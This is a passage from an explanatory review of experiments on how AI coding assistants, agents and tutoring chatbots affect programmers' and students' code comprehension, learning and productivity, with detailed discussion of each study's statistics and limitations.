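Results also differed widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Undergraduates averaged 82% with AI and 85% without. When master's students wrote a set of tests from scratch, AI raised median completion from 42.5% to 100%, but the average share of correct answers was 55% with AI and 93% without. Only 12 students did this task, split between the two conditions, so the exact figures are unreliable.

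The effect was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why a developer chose a particular approach, and Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* concludes that the loss is concentrated there. The data don't establish that the effects on open and closed questions differ, because the odds ratios, 0.45 for open questions and 0.61 for closed ones, have widely overlapping intervals. The newsletter also notes that the professionals and researchers, analysed on their own, showed a loss too, but were too few for a significant result.

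Oertel and colleagues tested a task closer to a reviewer's job. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java program alone and another with an AI chat tool. For a third program, they read only the description. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and the participants looked for them without AI.

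| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with AI | Had never seen it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time writing the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | |
| Time looking for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |

AI saved people ten minutes of writing and added only 30 seconds to their search for faults. But of the four faults in each program, they missed 0.8 on average when they had used AI, compared with 0.46 when they had written the program alone. If each missed fault took more than about 28 minutes to deal with later, the extra misses would cancel the time saved. A fault that sends a patient's diagnosis to the wrong phone would do far more harm than the loss of 28 minutes, while one that misaligns a heading might do none.

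Participants relied heavily on memory here too. They said they had recognised 59% of the faults they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code they wrote with AI. That advantage would probably shrink over a few months. Five participants also said their earlier mistakes had shown them where to look, which fits Shen and Tamkin's view that people learn from errors they resolve themselves. One participant, who had barely checked the AI's code, described moving on as soon as the tests passed.

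### Experienced developers with an agent

Agents leave people with less to do than chat tools do. In *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026), 24 developers worked on unfamiliar code with Copilot's agent or its question-and-answer mode. The agent cut the average time by 61.7% but did not significantly improve correctness, and developers moved from collaborating with the tool to passively supervising it.

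In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to add features to a golf application of about 67,000 lines that none of them had seen before. Each developer worked for up to two hours and 15 minutes. The researchers counted how many of 136 automated tests each person's work passed. They also asked the developers to explain their process and their solution for the first two tasks, and graded the explanations out of 14.

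Eight of the ten developers were in the upper half on both success and understanding, or in the lower half on both. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, and said "I didn't really look at any files". This developer told the agent to check its own work in 30% of prompts. The other passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding.

These two cases show that an experienced developer can deliver working features without being able to explain them, and that understanding the code doesn't guarantee fast progress, but two people are too few to show how common either case is. The agreement among the other eight is also looser than it sounds, because the four in the upper half averaged 10.8 for understanding and the four in the lower half averaged 8.5, and two developers were within one test of the dividing line for success.

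### Does anyone need to understand every line?

Few engineers ever understood every line of the systems they worked on. They used libraries they had never read and left other parts to colleagues. It is still unclear how much of the code an engineer needs to understand when an agent can explain it on request and repair much of what breaks.

People who think engineers can manage with less understanding can point out that none of these experiments let participants use an agent while researchers tested their understanding, though a working engineer would normally have one. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study often failed to recognise their own code, but an agent could have found the relevant function in seconds. Today's agents are also much stronger than GPT-4.1. The developer who had looked at hardly any files passed 112 tests, while the four who did well on both measures averaged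 104.5.

The main reply is that someone must know enough to ask the right question. Suppose the clinic's program checks for opt-outs only at booking, so a patient who opts out the next day still gets a text. If the agent also assumed that one check was enough when it wrote the tests, they all pass. The agent could explain the check if asked, but an engineer who doesn't know that it happens at booking has no reason to ask. A second agent might raise the problem unprompted, so the dispute depends heavily on how often agents do that.

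People also don't necessarily learn from the explanations available to them. Balepur and colleagues' agent summarised its edits, yet its users still knew less about their code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, participants who were trying to understand code did not understand it better with AI help. htmx's *Code is Cheap(er)* adds that as AI produces more code, understanding it all takes more work.

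brennan.day's *Adding Thousands of Lines to Your Codebase Isn't Impressive. It's Actually Bad* raises a further objection to the comparison with compilers: the same request to an AI can produce different code each time. This matters if a team regenerates its program from instructions, but once the agent has written the code, the team can test it like any other program.

The two sides may disagree less than the phrase "every line" suggests. Qiao and colleagues graded developers on the central mechanisms of a solution, such as where a function sits, how data moves and what triggers it. The four who did well on both measures had source files open for only 1.5% of the session. They spent about a quarter of it watching the agent work, and they tested the running application more than the others did. Apparently they could explain how their features worked without reading the code line by line.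 But everyone in the study had at least three years of professional experience with the same technologies, and a junior engineer watching the same agent might learn much less.

Beginners can also catch up later if someone points out that they don't understand their code. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a project course in which the students who relied most on AI understood very little of their code halfway through. Comprehension improved after instructors pointed this out, and some teams improved while still using AI heavily. The course had no comparison group, so the students might have improved anyway.

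To show that engineers can do without this understanding, researchers would have to find that people who lack it but have a current agent handle faults and new requirements as well as people who understand the code. Some of the faults would need to pass every test. To show that understanding is still necessary, researchers would have to find that people without it do worse even when they can use an agent, and that this leads to serious mistakes.

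One experiment could test both claims. Junior engineers would build a system with agents, and a randomly chosen half would then study the code until they could explain its main mechanisms. Months later, everyone would use an agent to find a hidden fault and handle an unexpected client request. The analysis would weigh any benefit of studying against the hours it took, which the other half could have used to build something else.

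## Classroom experiments and what they show when pooled

Most of the experiments described so far lasted no more than a few hours, and many participants could already program. Beginners taking a course spend weeks on related material, get feedback and have time to catch up, so AI might affect them differently.

Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) reported an early, reassuring result in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*. They taught Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17 who had never written code as text. About half had access to Codex, an OpenAI model that turned written descriptions into code.

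Over seven 90-minute sessions, the children worked through 45 pairs of exercises. In each pair they first wrote a short program and then changed it by hand, and the Codex group could use the model only for the first part. The researchers had paired the children by their scores on a test of Scratch, a language for beginners made of blocks, and randomly put one child from each pair in each group. The children took tests without AI a day after the training and again a week later:

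| Average score | Trained with Codex | Trained without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing programs in training (Codex available to one group) | 80% | 44% |
| Changing programs in training, no AI | 66% | 58% |
| Writing programs, next day | 61% | 63% |
| Changing programs, next day | 60% | 59% |
| Writing programs, a week later | 59% | 50% |
| Changing programs, a week later | 48% | 35% |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. The children who used Codex did far better than the others while they had it, and about as well once it was gone. They also skipped fewer tasks in the final test (14% compared with 33%), whereas Liu and colleagues found that adults who had just lost an AI tended to skip more.

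However, the study was too small to rule out harm. The 95% interval for the difference in next-day scores on writing programs, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 17 points worse with Codex to 13 points better. Kazemitabaar and colleagues warn that an effect may exist even where they found no significant difference.

The course also made it hard to rely entirely on the AI. Children submitted Codex's code unchanged in about half of the exercises where they used it, but they then had to modify a working program by hand. Instructors sent back incorrect work with individual feedback. The study therefore tested AI combined with compulsory practice, and a student who delegates a whole assignment gets much less of that practice.

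### Remembering code and being able to write it

Bergh and Vassar published a less reassuring result in September 2026. They gave 55 first-year computing students 30 minutes to complete three functions in C. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other could search Google with its AI features switched off. Both groups then answered ten open questions from memory, and the same ten again 48 hours later.

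| Average score | ChatGPT | Web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

All three differences were significant, and the effect sizes for recall, 0.71 and 0.77, are about as large as the one in the Trio trial. The groups forgot at a similar rate, so the ChatGPT users had apparently learned less to begin with. But recalling material helps people remember it, so the first quiz may have slowed forgetting in both groups.

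The quiz measured memory of the session's code more than programming skill. Some questions covered general concepts, but others were about details of the code that students had just submitted. On the first question, students had to reproduce a line of that code, which an engineer could look up when needed. Immediately after the session, 85% of the web-search group reproduced the line accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group.

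That question accounts for about 3 points of the 12-point gap between the groups. No student had to write a new program without AI, so those who did badly on the quiz might still have been able to write one. Balepur and colleagues found a similar contrast. Agent users often failed to recognise their own code but predicted the effects of changes as well as chatbot users did.

The ChatGPT average also combines two ways of working. Of the 29 ChatGPT users, 15 pasted in the task and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT for checking or debugging. If those 14 did as well on the first quiz as the web-search group, the other 15 would have averaged only about 30%. ChatGPT users also finished in 16 minutes on average, compared with 24 for the others, so they may have remembered less just because they spent less time on the material.

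An experiment by Sankaranarayanan (2026), which Mayr summarises, came closer to testing skill. Novices had to fix a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which parts of a program run. For example, two copies of the clinic's program might both read a reminder as unsent, and both send it. Eighteen of the 26 novices who had no AI fixed the fault, compared with only 6 of the 26 who had used AI freely until it was suddenly switched off. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the experiment tested only one fault.

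Other results are less clear. Bassner and colleagues (2026), whom Mayr also cites, found that AI raised students' exercise scores and reduced their frustration, but found no improvement in learning or comprehension.

*ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver, 2025) used a counterbalanced design. One section of a C course had ChatGPT for an assignment on functions, and the other had it for an assignment on structures, which group related data such as a book's title and price. If one section is stronger overall, this should help ChatGPT's results on one assignment and hurt them on the other. Students with ChatGPT finished the functions assignment in 8 minutes instead of 40, and the structures assignment in 14 instead of 32. On short concept quizzes afterwards, they did significantly better on structures, but there was no significant overall difference on functions.

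This is weak evidence either way. Only 27 students took part, and they chose their own sections. Before the functions assignment, 92% of the ChatGPT section already showed a correct understanding of the concept, compared with 20% of the other section. The paper also contradicts itself on code quality. According to the text, ChatGPT users wrote better code on the second assignment, but they scored lower in four of the five categories in the table.

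### Asking for answers or for explanations

*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two randomised experiments that tested students on new programming questions. German university students, nearly all new to Python or beginners, took a test, spent 45 minutes on short lessons with exercises, and took a second test without AI. Some could use ChatGPT during the lessons. Students earned one euro for each question they solved on the second test, so they had more reason to learn than the developers in the Trio trial.

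In the first experiment, with 107 students, the ChatGPT group improved by 5.4 questions out of 20 and the other group by 4.8. The laboratory's computers turned out to block copying and pasting, so Lehmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with 69 students who could copy and paste. This time the ChatGPT group improved by 5.0 questions and the other group by 4.2. Neither difference was significant.

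Being able to paste led students to ask the AI for about three more solutions each, but not for more explanations. They made 42% of their solution requests before trying the exercise.

Lehmann and colleagues call this using AI as a substitute for learning activities, as opposed to a complement such as asking for an explanation. They argue that substitution lets students cover more topics but leaves them understanding each one less. ChatGPT users who could paste finished 1.73 more exercises than those who couldn't, and each extra exercise went with 0.67 more correct answers on the final test. But among students who had finished equally many exercises, those who could paste gave 1.41 fewer correct answers. The net effect in questions was

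1.73 × 0.67 − 1.41 ≈ −0.25,

which is indistinguishable from zero. This resembles Goedecke's suggestion that developers who learn less from each task with AI could make up for it by doing more tasks.

The split between the two effects is less certain than their total. The analysis counts an exercise as finished even if ChatGPT solved it, so it compares some students who did the work with others who didn't. Bergh and Vassar did not adjust their results for time spent because AI had changed how long students took, and the same objection applies here.

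Asking for explanations was associated with better understanding of each topic, but not with a higher total score. Students chose what to ask, so the link with understanding may reflect the kind of student who asks for explanations. The six students in the first experiment who had ChatGPT but never used it improved by 7.8 questions, more than the average in either group.

ChatGPT users also overestimated their learning by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. But in the Trio trial, the AI group rated its learning lower than the other group did. Perhaps complete beginners don't know enough to notice what they missed.

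Lehmann and colleagues found clearer signs of harm in homework from 113 graduate students in two Python courses in 2023. They measured how closely each answer resembled ChatGPT's. To separate the effect of AI from differences between students, they used ChatGPT outages, which cut off access regardless of students' ability. They estimate that submitting an answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered grades on later questions by 6 points out of 100.

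The direction of this result is more believable than its size. It implies that ten answers identical to ChatGPT's would lower every later grade by 60 points compared with ten answers that had nothing in common with ChatGPT's, which is hard to believe when the average grade was 95. Students could also use ChatGPT on the later questions, so their grades don't cleanly measure what they could do alone.

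### Do weaker students lose most?

The claim that AI harms weaker students most comes largely from *The Widening Gap* (2024), by Prather, Reeves and colleagues. Bergh and Vassar cite it and a later study for the finding that stronger novices question an AI's suggestions and work them into their own reasoning, while struggling novices tend to accept them uncritically and come to depend on the tool. But watching students work with AI can't show what they would have learned without it.

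Two of the experiments above can test the claim, because the researchers measured prior knowledge and gave only some students AI. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study, children in the upper half on the Scratch test who trained with Codex scored 86% on writing programs a week later, compared with 63% for those who trained without it. Children in the lower half scored 34% with Codex and 36% without. Lehmann and colleagues found that AI raised the final scores of students in the upper half by about 2.6 questions and left those in the lower half almost unchanged.

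In both studies, the gap widened because stronger students gained, with no clear overall loss for weaker ones. Lehmann and colleagues found that students with less prior knowledge understood each topic less when they used AI, and conclude that these students learn less with it. However, these students' total scores don't show a loss.

Even the evidence that AI widens the gap between stronger and weaker students is modest. Among the children, Codex's effect differed by 25 points between the upper and lower halves, with a standard error of about 12.5, which makes the difference borderline significant. In the German experiments, the ChatGPT groups started, by chance, with higher test scores, and the analysis classified students only as above or below the median. Some of the apparent benefit to stronger students could therefore reflect knowledge they already had.

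Cognitive load theory predicts the opposite pattern, with support helping beginners most. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that children who already understood loops from Scratch could read the generated Python and learn from it. Code without an explanation is a poor worked example for a child who can't read it. The stronger students in both studies were still beginners, so neither study tested the theory's other prediction, that support holds back advanced learners.

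### Ten studies in one average

Pooling is one way to find the overall pattern in such varied results. Maier and colleagues combined 11 effect sizes from ten studies of learning, covering 1,069 people. They included the study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues but not the one by Lehmann and colleagues. They used a random-effects model, which assumes that AI's true effect differs between settings and estimates the average, giving more weight to more precise results.

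The average of 0.14 looks like a small benefit. However, three of the studies let the AI group keep using AI in the final test:

| AI in the final test | Effect sizes | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| Not allowed | 8 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| All studies | 11 | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |

The studies that allowed AI measured assisted performance, and the others measured learning. Treating both as learning is like comparing Anna's score with AI to Ben's score without it. A simple average shows how the apparent gain arises:

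(3 × 0.76 + 8 × (−0.06)) / 11 ≈ 0.16.

This is close to the published 0.14, which differs slightly because the studies carry unequal weight. If six of the 11 results had come from tests that allowed AI, the same calculation would give about 0.39, even if students had learned no more. The relevant figure for what students can do alone is −0.06.

Much of the underlying research is also weak. Most of the studies were quasi-experiments. Maier and colleagues rated all three studies that allowed AI during the test as having a high or critical risk of bias. The five estimates with a lower risk of bias all come from tests without AI and average −0.04.

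### No significant effect is not the same as no effect

The interval for tests without AI runs from −0.36 to 0.24, so the average effect could be a modest loss or a small gain.

To show that AI makes practically no difference, researchers must choose the smallest effect that matters and rule out anything larger. If that threshold is 0.2, the confidence interval must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. A single trial that found exactly no difference would need about 190 students in each group to meet this standard. The larger of the two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues had 107 students in total.

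The pooled studies have enough participants for a precise estimate, but their results differ too much to give one. A single trial with all 1,069 participants would have an interval of about 0.12 either side of its estimate, while the pooled interval is about 0.33 either side. Maier and colleagues attribute 86% of the variation in results to real differences between studies and the rest to chance.

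These differences help explain why some trials found serious harm even though the average effect is near zero. Maier and colleagues estimate that the variance of the true effects is 0.25, and that whether the test allowed AI explains 45% of it. The remaining variance is about 0.14, which is a standard deviation of 0.37. If true effects in tests without AI follow a bell curve centered on −0.06, AI lowers learning by at least 0.2 in about a third of settings and raises it by at least 0.2 in about a quarter. The drops of 0.7 to 0.8 in the Trio trial and in the experiment by Bergh and Vassar are near the low end of this curve but consistent with its average.

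Newer results would probably lower the average a little. Adding those two trials and both experiments by Lehmann and colleagues to the eight estimates from tests without AI, with equal weight for each, would lower it from −0.06 to about −0.13. This figure is rough because a systematic search might find other studies, and Bergh and Vassar largely measured memory.

Differences in practice and rewards may explain why the effects vary. In the Trio trial and in the experiment by Bergh and Vassar, people could let AI do the work and then answered questions about it, with no practice in between and no reward for remembering. The children with Codex had to change programs by hand, and the German students earned money for later scores. Practice or rewards might protect learning, but none of these studies varied either one on its own.

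### Productivity and the age of the evidence

Maier and colleagues analysed productivity separately, using 16 effect sizes from 14 studies. Nine studies timed people on tasks, four counted commits (saved changes to a project), and one counted lines of code. The average gain of 0.33 is statistically significant but comes mainly from laboratory tasks. Studies with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the rest, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

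This average also includes the children who learned Python with Codex, because they finished their exercises faster. Their result is one of the two that influence the average most, and leaving out a single study can lower it to 0.24. The average therefore depends partly on how quickly children completed exercises, though managers might take it as a forecast for their engineers.

Maier and colleagues also recalculated the average productivity effect as they added each study in order of publication. The average barely changed between 2022 and 2025, and they suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. But a running average responds slowly to new results. If the first 14 results averaged 0.33 and two new ones came in at 0.8, the average would rise only to 0.39. METR's 2026 pilot provides more direct evidence that the model matters. People with a newer model worked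 1.8 times as fast as people with an older one.

The studies of learning are just as dated, and none of them used a coding agent. Seven of the ten lasted less than ten weeks. All the participants were school pupils or university students, so the pooled average includes no junior engineers learning on the job.

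## Trials of AI tools designed to teach instead of answer

Most of the experiments so far gave learners a general-purpose chatbot or a coding agent, both of which will produce a complete solution on request. If people learn less because they skip the work, an AI that left the work to them might not reduce their learning.

### One question, two chatbots

Designers have tried several ways of leaving the work to the learner. A tutoring chatbot can give hints or reveal a solution one step at a time. A coding tool can write code but hold it back until the learner explains it. Other tools wait for the learner's attempt and then comment on it. Teachers can also limit when AI is available by making students try a problem first or taking the AI away at intervals.

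Suppose a student has to find the line through the point (−2, 3) and parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, and types "What is the answer?" into an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot explains that the given line has a slope of 2/3, that parallel lines have equal slopes, and that the answer is therefore 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The student can copy this down without knowing what a slope is.

A tutoring chatbot that gets the same message asks what the student has done so far and where they are stuck. If they haven't started, it asks what they know about the slopes of parallel lines. If they think the first line has a slope of 2, it tells them to rearrange the equation before reading off the slope. It never gives the full solution, but it confirms a correct answer and may ask the student to explain it.

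The problem and both chatbots come from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), the clearest test of this idea. The test was in school mathematics, and PNAS published the paper in 2025.

### Harm removed, but no gain

In autumn 2023, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute sessions with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on set problems and took a closed-book exam with very similar ones. Classes differed only in what students could use while practising. Some had just textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to withhold solutions. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, with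 advice on how to respond to them.

| Estimated score out of 100 | Practice, with any AI | Exam, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, while GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged.

The loss with GPT Base is about 0.2 standard deviations, much smaller than the 0.74 in the Trio trial. The 95% interval for GPT Tutor runs from about −0.11 to +0.08, which is narrow enough to rule out even a small effect in either direction, unlike the intervals in most of the classroom trials. The teaching design therefore removed the harm, but GPT Tutor users learned no more than students with a textbook, despite having more than doubled their practice scores. They believed they had done better on the exam, while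 GPT Base users didn't realise they had done worse.

Students seem to have copied GPT Base's answers without reading them closely. In the chat logs, they most often just asked for the answer. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its arithmetic errors, which students should have found easier to catch, hurt practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors. GPT Base may have harmed learning by teaching students things that were wrong, but its reasoning errors lowered practice scores without detectably lowering scores on the matching exam questions, which also suggests copying. In PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, describes students using standard tools as "an answer machine".

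Current models would rarely get these problems wrong. The researchers estimate that an error-free GPT Base would have raised practice scores about as much as GPT Tutor did. They estimate that exam scores would have been 3.5 points lower than without AI, but the interval runs from about 9 points lower to 2 points higher. Copying from an accurate AI probably still reduces learning, but this trial alone can't establish that. It also can't separate the effect of withholding answers from that of the teachers' notes, because GPT Tutor had both.

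KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* describes an experiment with a tutor that followed similar rules. Fewer than 200 undergraduates took part, and they learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in their usual class. The physicists who built the tutor told it to write no more than a few sentences at a time, reveal one step per message, and encourage students to try each step themselves. Because they compared it with a class and not with an ordinary chatbot, the gain might have come more from private, self-paced study than from the rules about answers.

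### Explaining code before using it

Evidence from programming is more limited. Three studies published in 2026 tried teaching tools on programming work, and only one, the race-condition experiment, measured learning. One group in that experiment had a teaching tool. For the experiment, reported in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) gave 78 novices 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses, then 30 minutes to repair a fault in it without AI.

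Sankaranarayanan had created the fault by deleting `await` from the enrolment code and removing the code that undid a failed enrolment. The page then showed a course as added without waiting for the database, and the course could vanish when the user reloaded. The same fault on the clinic's website might show patients a confirmation of an opt-out that the database had never saved.

A third of the novices wrote the application by hand, and a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. The rest used the same model with an "Explanation Gate". Whenever they tried to add the AI's code to their program, a window opened where they had to explain the code's logic and how it handled state updates (changes to the data the program holds). GPT-4o scored each explanation from 1 to 5, and the gate blocked the code until the score reached 3. Novices who scored lower got guiding questions. Under the scoring guide,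 saying that clicking a button adds the course gets a 1, and saying that `await` makes the program wait for the database before it updates the list gets a 3.

| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score for the application | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average time to build it | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Repaired the fault without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

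The gate added about 16 minutes and raised the share of successful repairs by 38 percentage points compared with unrestricted AI (95% interval roughly 14 to 63). Novices encountered it six to seven times on average and typically needed two or more attempts to pass. At first, 72% of them called it annoying or an obstacle, but 64% of those in the gate group who repaired the fault said it was the only reason they had known where to look.

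That answer also points to a weakness in the experiment. The gate's questions were always about state updates, and the fault was in a state update. The scoring guide's example of a passing explanation even describes the keyword that Sankaranarayanan later deleted. Participants may therefore have learned about state updates but little about the rest of the program. A fault in the code that detects timetable clashes would have better tested whether explaining code builds general understanding.

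The gate also slowed novices down. Those who used it spent 36 minutes writing, studying or explaining code, compared with 19 minutes for those with unrestricted AI. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the slowdown may have helped by itself. A fourth group that only had to wait two minutes before adding each piece of code would show whether the explanations mattered.

The trial also doesn't show that the gate teaches as well as writing code by hand. The difference between 16 and 18 successes is too small to be meaningful in groups of this size. Everyone with AI had a working enrolment function before the fault was introduced, but the paper doesn't confirm that everyone who wrote by hand did. The repair task followed immediately, so the result doesn't show what people would remember a month later.

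Among the people who had used unrestricted AI, the six who repaired the fault had asked it for explanations 4.2 times on average, while the 20 who failed had asked 0.4 times. Like the high scorers in the Trio trial, the six chose to work that way, so they may already have been stronger programmers.

### Help with testing and review

*Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of help with unit tests. Some students used TestCompass, which finds code no test has run yet and recommends a behaviour to check, an action that triggers it and the result to expect. The student then writes the test. Other students used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which could also write the tests.

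In the second of two tasks, TestCompass users spent 27 minutes on tests, compared with 9 for the others. They wrote fewer tests (18 on average, compared with 28), and these caught 81% of the small faults the researchers introduced, compared with 92%. The difference in faults caught wasn't statistically significant, but there were only 18 students, so TestCompass could still be considerably worse. The study did not measure learning, though students rated their own knowledge of testing at 3 out of 5 on average both before and after the session, whichever tool they used.

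TestCompass may give students practice in the wrong skill. For the clinic, it might recommend cancelling two appointments in a row, running the program and checking that neither patient gets a text. Choosing that test case takes judgement, but the tool does it for the student, who still has to write the test, which agents do well. If judgement is the scarcer skill, beginners might learn more by choosing the cases themselves and letting the AI write the code. Fang and colleagues didn't try this.

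*AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (Oliveira, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied final-year master's students at the University of Melbourne who were writing software for real clients. Whenever a student proposed a change to the team's code, an OpenAI model commented on it, using a checklist that included naming, duplicated code and the handling of user input. The researchers wanted students to work out the fixes themselves, but their published prompt doesn't tell the model to leave out corrected code.

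About a third of the changes that the AI reviewed were edited again. That figure includes edits that had nothing to do with the AI's comments, so it is weak evidence that students acted on them. The evidence that the tool was useful comes from students' opinions. Eighty students wrote reflections, which counted for 8% of their grade, and 16 answered a voluntary survey. These responses can show that students found the comments helpful for discussing code quality, but nobody tested whether the students became better reviewers.

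### Do hints teach more than answers?

Bastani and colleagues' result made hints look clearly better than answers. In March 2026, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues published *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review of research relevant to schools. They concluded from 20 causal studies that tools with guardrails showed more promise than general-purpose ones. When Stanford's AI Hub for Education updated the review in November, its collection had grown to 1,686 papers. Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 with strong causal evidence, 42 of them about tools for students.

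The newer studies weaken the case for hints. In one by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 gave 199 American college students feedback on practice tasks. Those who immediately saw the correct answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Cognitive load theory would predict this for beginners. Walker and colleagues point out that teachers wrote the guidance behind GPT Tutor, whereas GPT-5 generated its own hints. Writing good hints may depend on knowing which mistakes students usually make.

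Restricting when students can use AI has also had mixed results. American students who had to attempt a task before they could use AI didn't learn significantly more. At a university in Spain, a system that decided whether and when each student could use AI led to higher reading scores than unrestricted access, but not higher than no AI. Like GPT Tutor, it seems to have prevented harm without adding a benefit.

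Students have also learned more with ordinary chatbots when their task was to learn a topic. In an experiment by Anand and Idan, 179 undergraduates, mostly engineers, spent three days studying machine learning. Those who used ChatGPT scored higher on a test taken without AI than those who used other resources. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, but neither use helps consistently. Whether students are trying to learn a topic or finish an assignment may matter as much as the chatbot's design.

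*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the largest programming trial in the review, in which 770 Taiwanese high-school students took a five-month Python course with the same GPT-4o tutor. For some students, software chose each exercise based on how they had been working, while the rest followed a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Students given personalized exercises scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a certification exam without AI, and beginners gained most. The effect is small, but the trial was much longer and larger than most in this field. Because every student had the tutor, the trial doesn't show whether the tutor itself helped.

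Mayr summarises two smaller studies of programming tutors. Bassner and colleagues studied two AI groups, one of which used Iris, a tutor that offers advice without revealing the solution, and found that AI didn't improve learning. Ma and colleagues tested DBox, which helps learners break a problem into steps, on 24 people and reported larger learning gains than in a comparison condition.

Learning from a person might also avoid the harm. Gardella and colleagues had 22 novice and intermediate programmers work with either GitHub Copilot or a human partner, then repeat the tasks alone about a week later. According to Walker and colleagues, performance fell more after working with Copilot than after working with a person. The study is tiny, but it makes a comparison that Shen and Tamkin left for future research.

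### When learners can switch tools

A tool that withholds answers can protect learning only if people use it, and they can usually open an ordinary chatbot instead. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, a teacher and a staff member watched each class to keep students off other websites. The trial therefore measured GPT Tutor's effect on students who had no alternative, whereas students doing homework usually have one.

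There is some evidence that learners do switch. Of the nine students whom Fang and colleagues assigned to TestCompass, one used only a general assistant, even though the study required screen recordings. The researchers counted this student in the general-assistant group, which slightly weakens the randomized comparison. Students who used TestCompass rated its helpfulness at 3.3 out of 5 on average, while the others gave their assistants 4.7. Some people in the early pilots for the Trio trial also used AI despite instructions not to.

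Walker and colleagues report that Rismanchian and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour on a mathematics platform used in American schools and colleges. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on text practice problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, their performance on text problems fell relative to graph problems. The researchers inferred from these patterns that students were using chatbots, so they can't say how many did.

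Making the final exam count doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from copying. Students in Bastani and colleagues' trial knew their exam scores would affect their grades, but most GPT Base users still asked for answers. Their practice scores also counted, though, so copying brought an immediate reward. Teachers could remove that reward by grading only work done without AI.

Learners who want to practise can also turn an answering tool into a teaching one. One student in the general-assistant group of Fang and colleagues' study asked the AI for a list of situations to test and an unfinished test file, and said they would do the rest themselves. Most of GPT Tutor's instructions were plain English that anyone could paste into a chatbot. The teachers' solutions were important when GPT-4 got half the problems wrong, but a current model needs them less. However, the learner can cancel the instructions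 at any time, and will be most tempted to when the problem gets hard.

Employers have more control over the tools their juniors use than schools have over the tools students use for homework. But employers also want the work finished, and building the application took about a third longer with Sankaranarayanan's gate than with unrestricted AI. A firm could limit the delay by using the gate only for code that the junior will later have to maintain.

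## Which skills and how much experience predict good work with AI

Employers care about the quality of juniors' work with AI, as well as what they learn from it. The claim that judgement and problem framing now matter more than coding is about work done with AI. Researchers can test it by measuring people's skills, giving everyone the same AI, and checking which skills predict good work.

### Building applications without seeing the code

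Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI and judging only how the result behaves, without reading the code. This is where knowledge of programming should be least useful. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, tested whether it still helps, using 100 university students in Zurich who had all taken an introductory computing course.

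Each student took three tests. The computing test had 12 questions on definitions, tracing code and completing code. The code was in a made-up programming language so that nobody had an advantage. For the writing test, students explained a technical concept to an educated non-expert in 300 to 450 words. The third test measured general reasoning with puzzles such as letter series and rotated shapes.

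The students also worked on three small web applications, including a meal planner, using an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. They could see the running application but not its code. They explored a working sample and had to describe it well enough for the agent to copy or extend it. They got no written specification, because they could have pasted it into the chat. One of the researchers graded each feature without knowing whose work it was, and the average score was 45%.

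| Skill | Correlation with application score | Share of variance | Correlation after adjusting for reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | 0.39 | 15% | 0.28 |
| Writing | 0.29 | 8% | 0.19 (not significant) |
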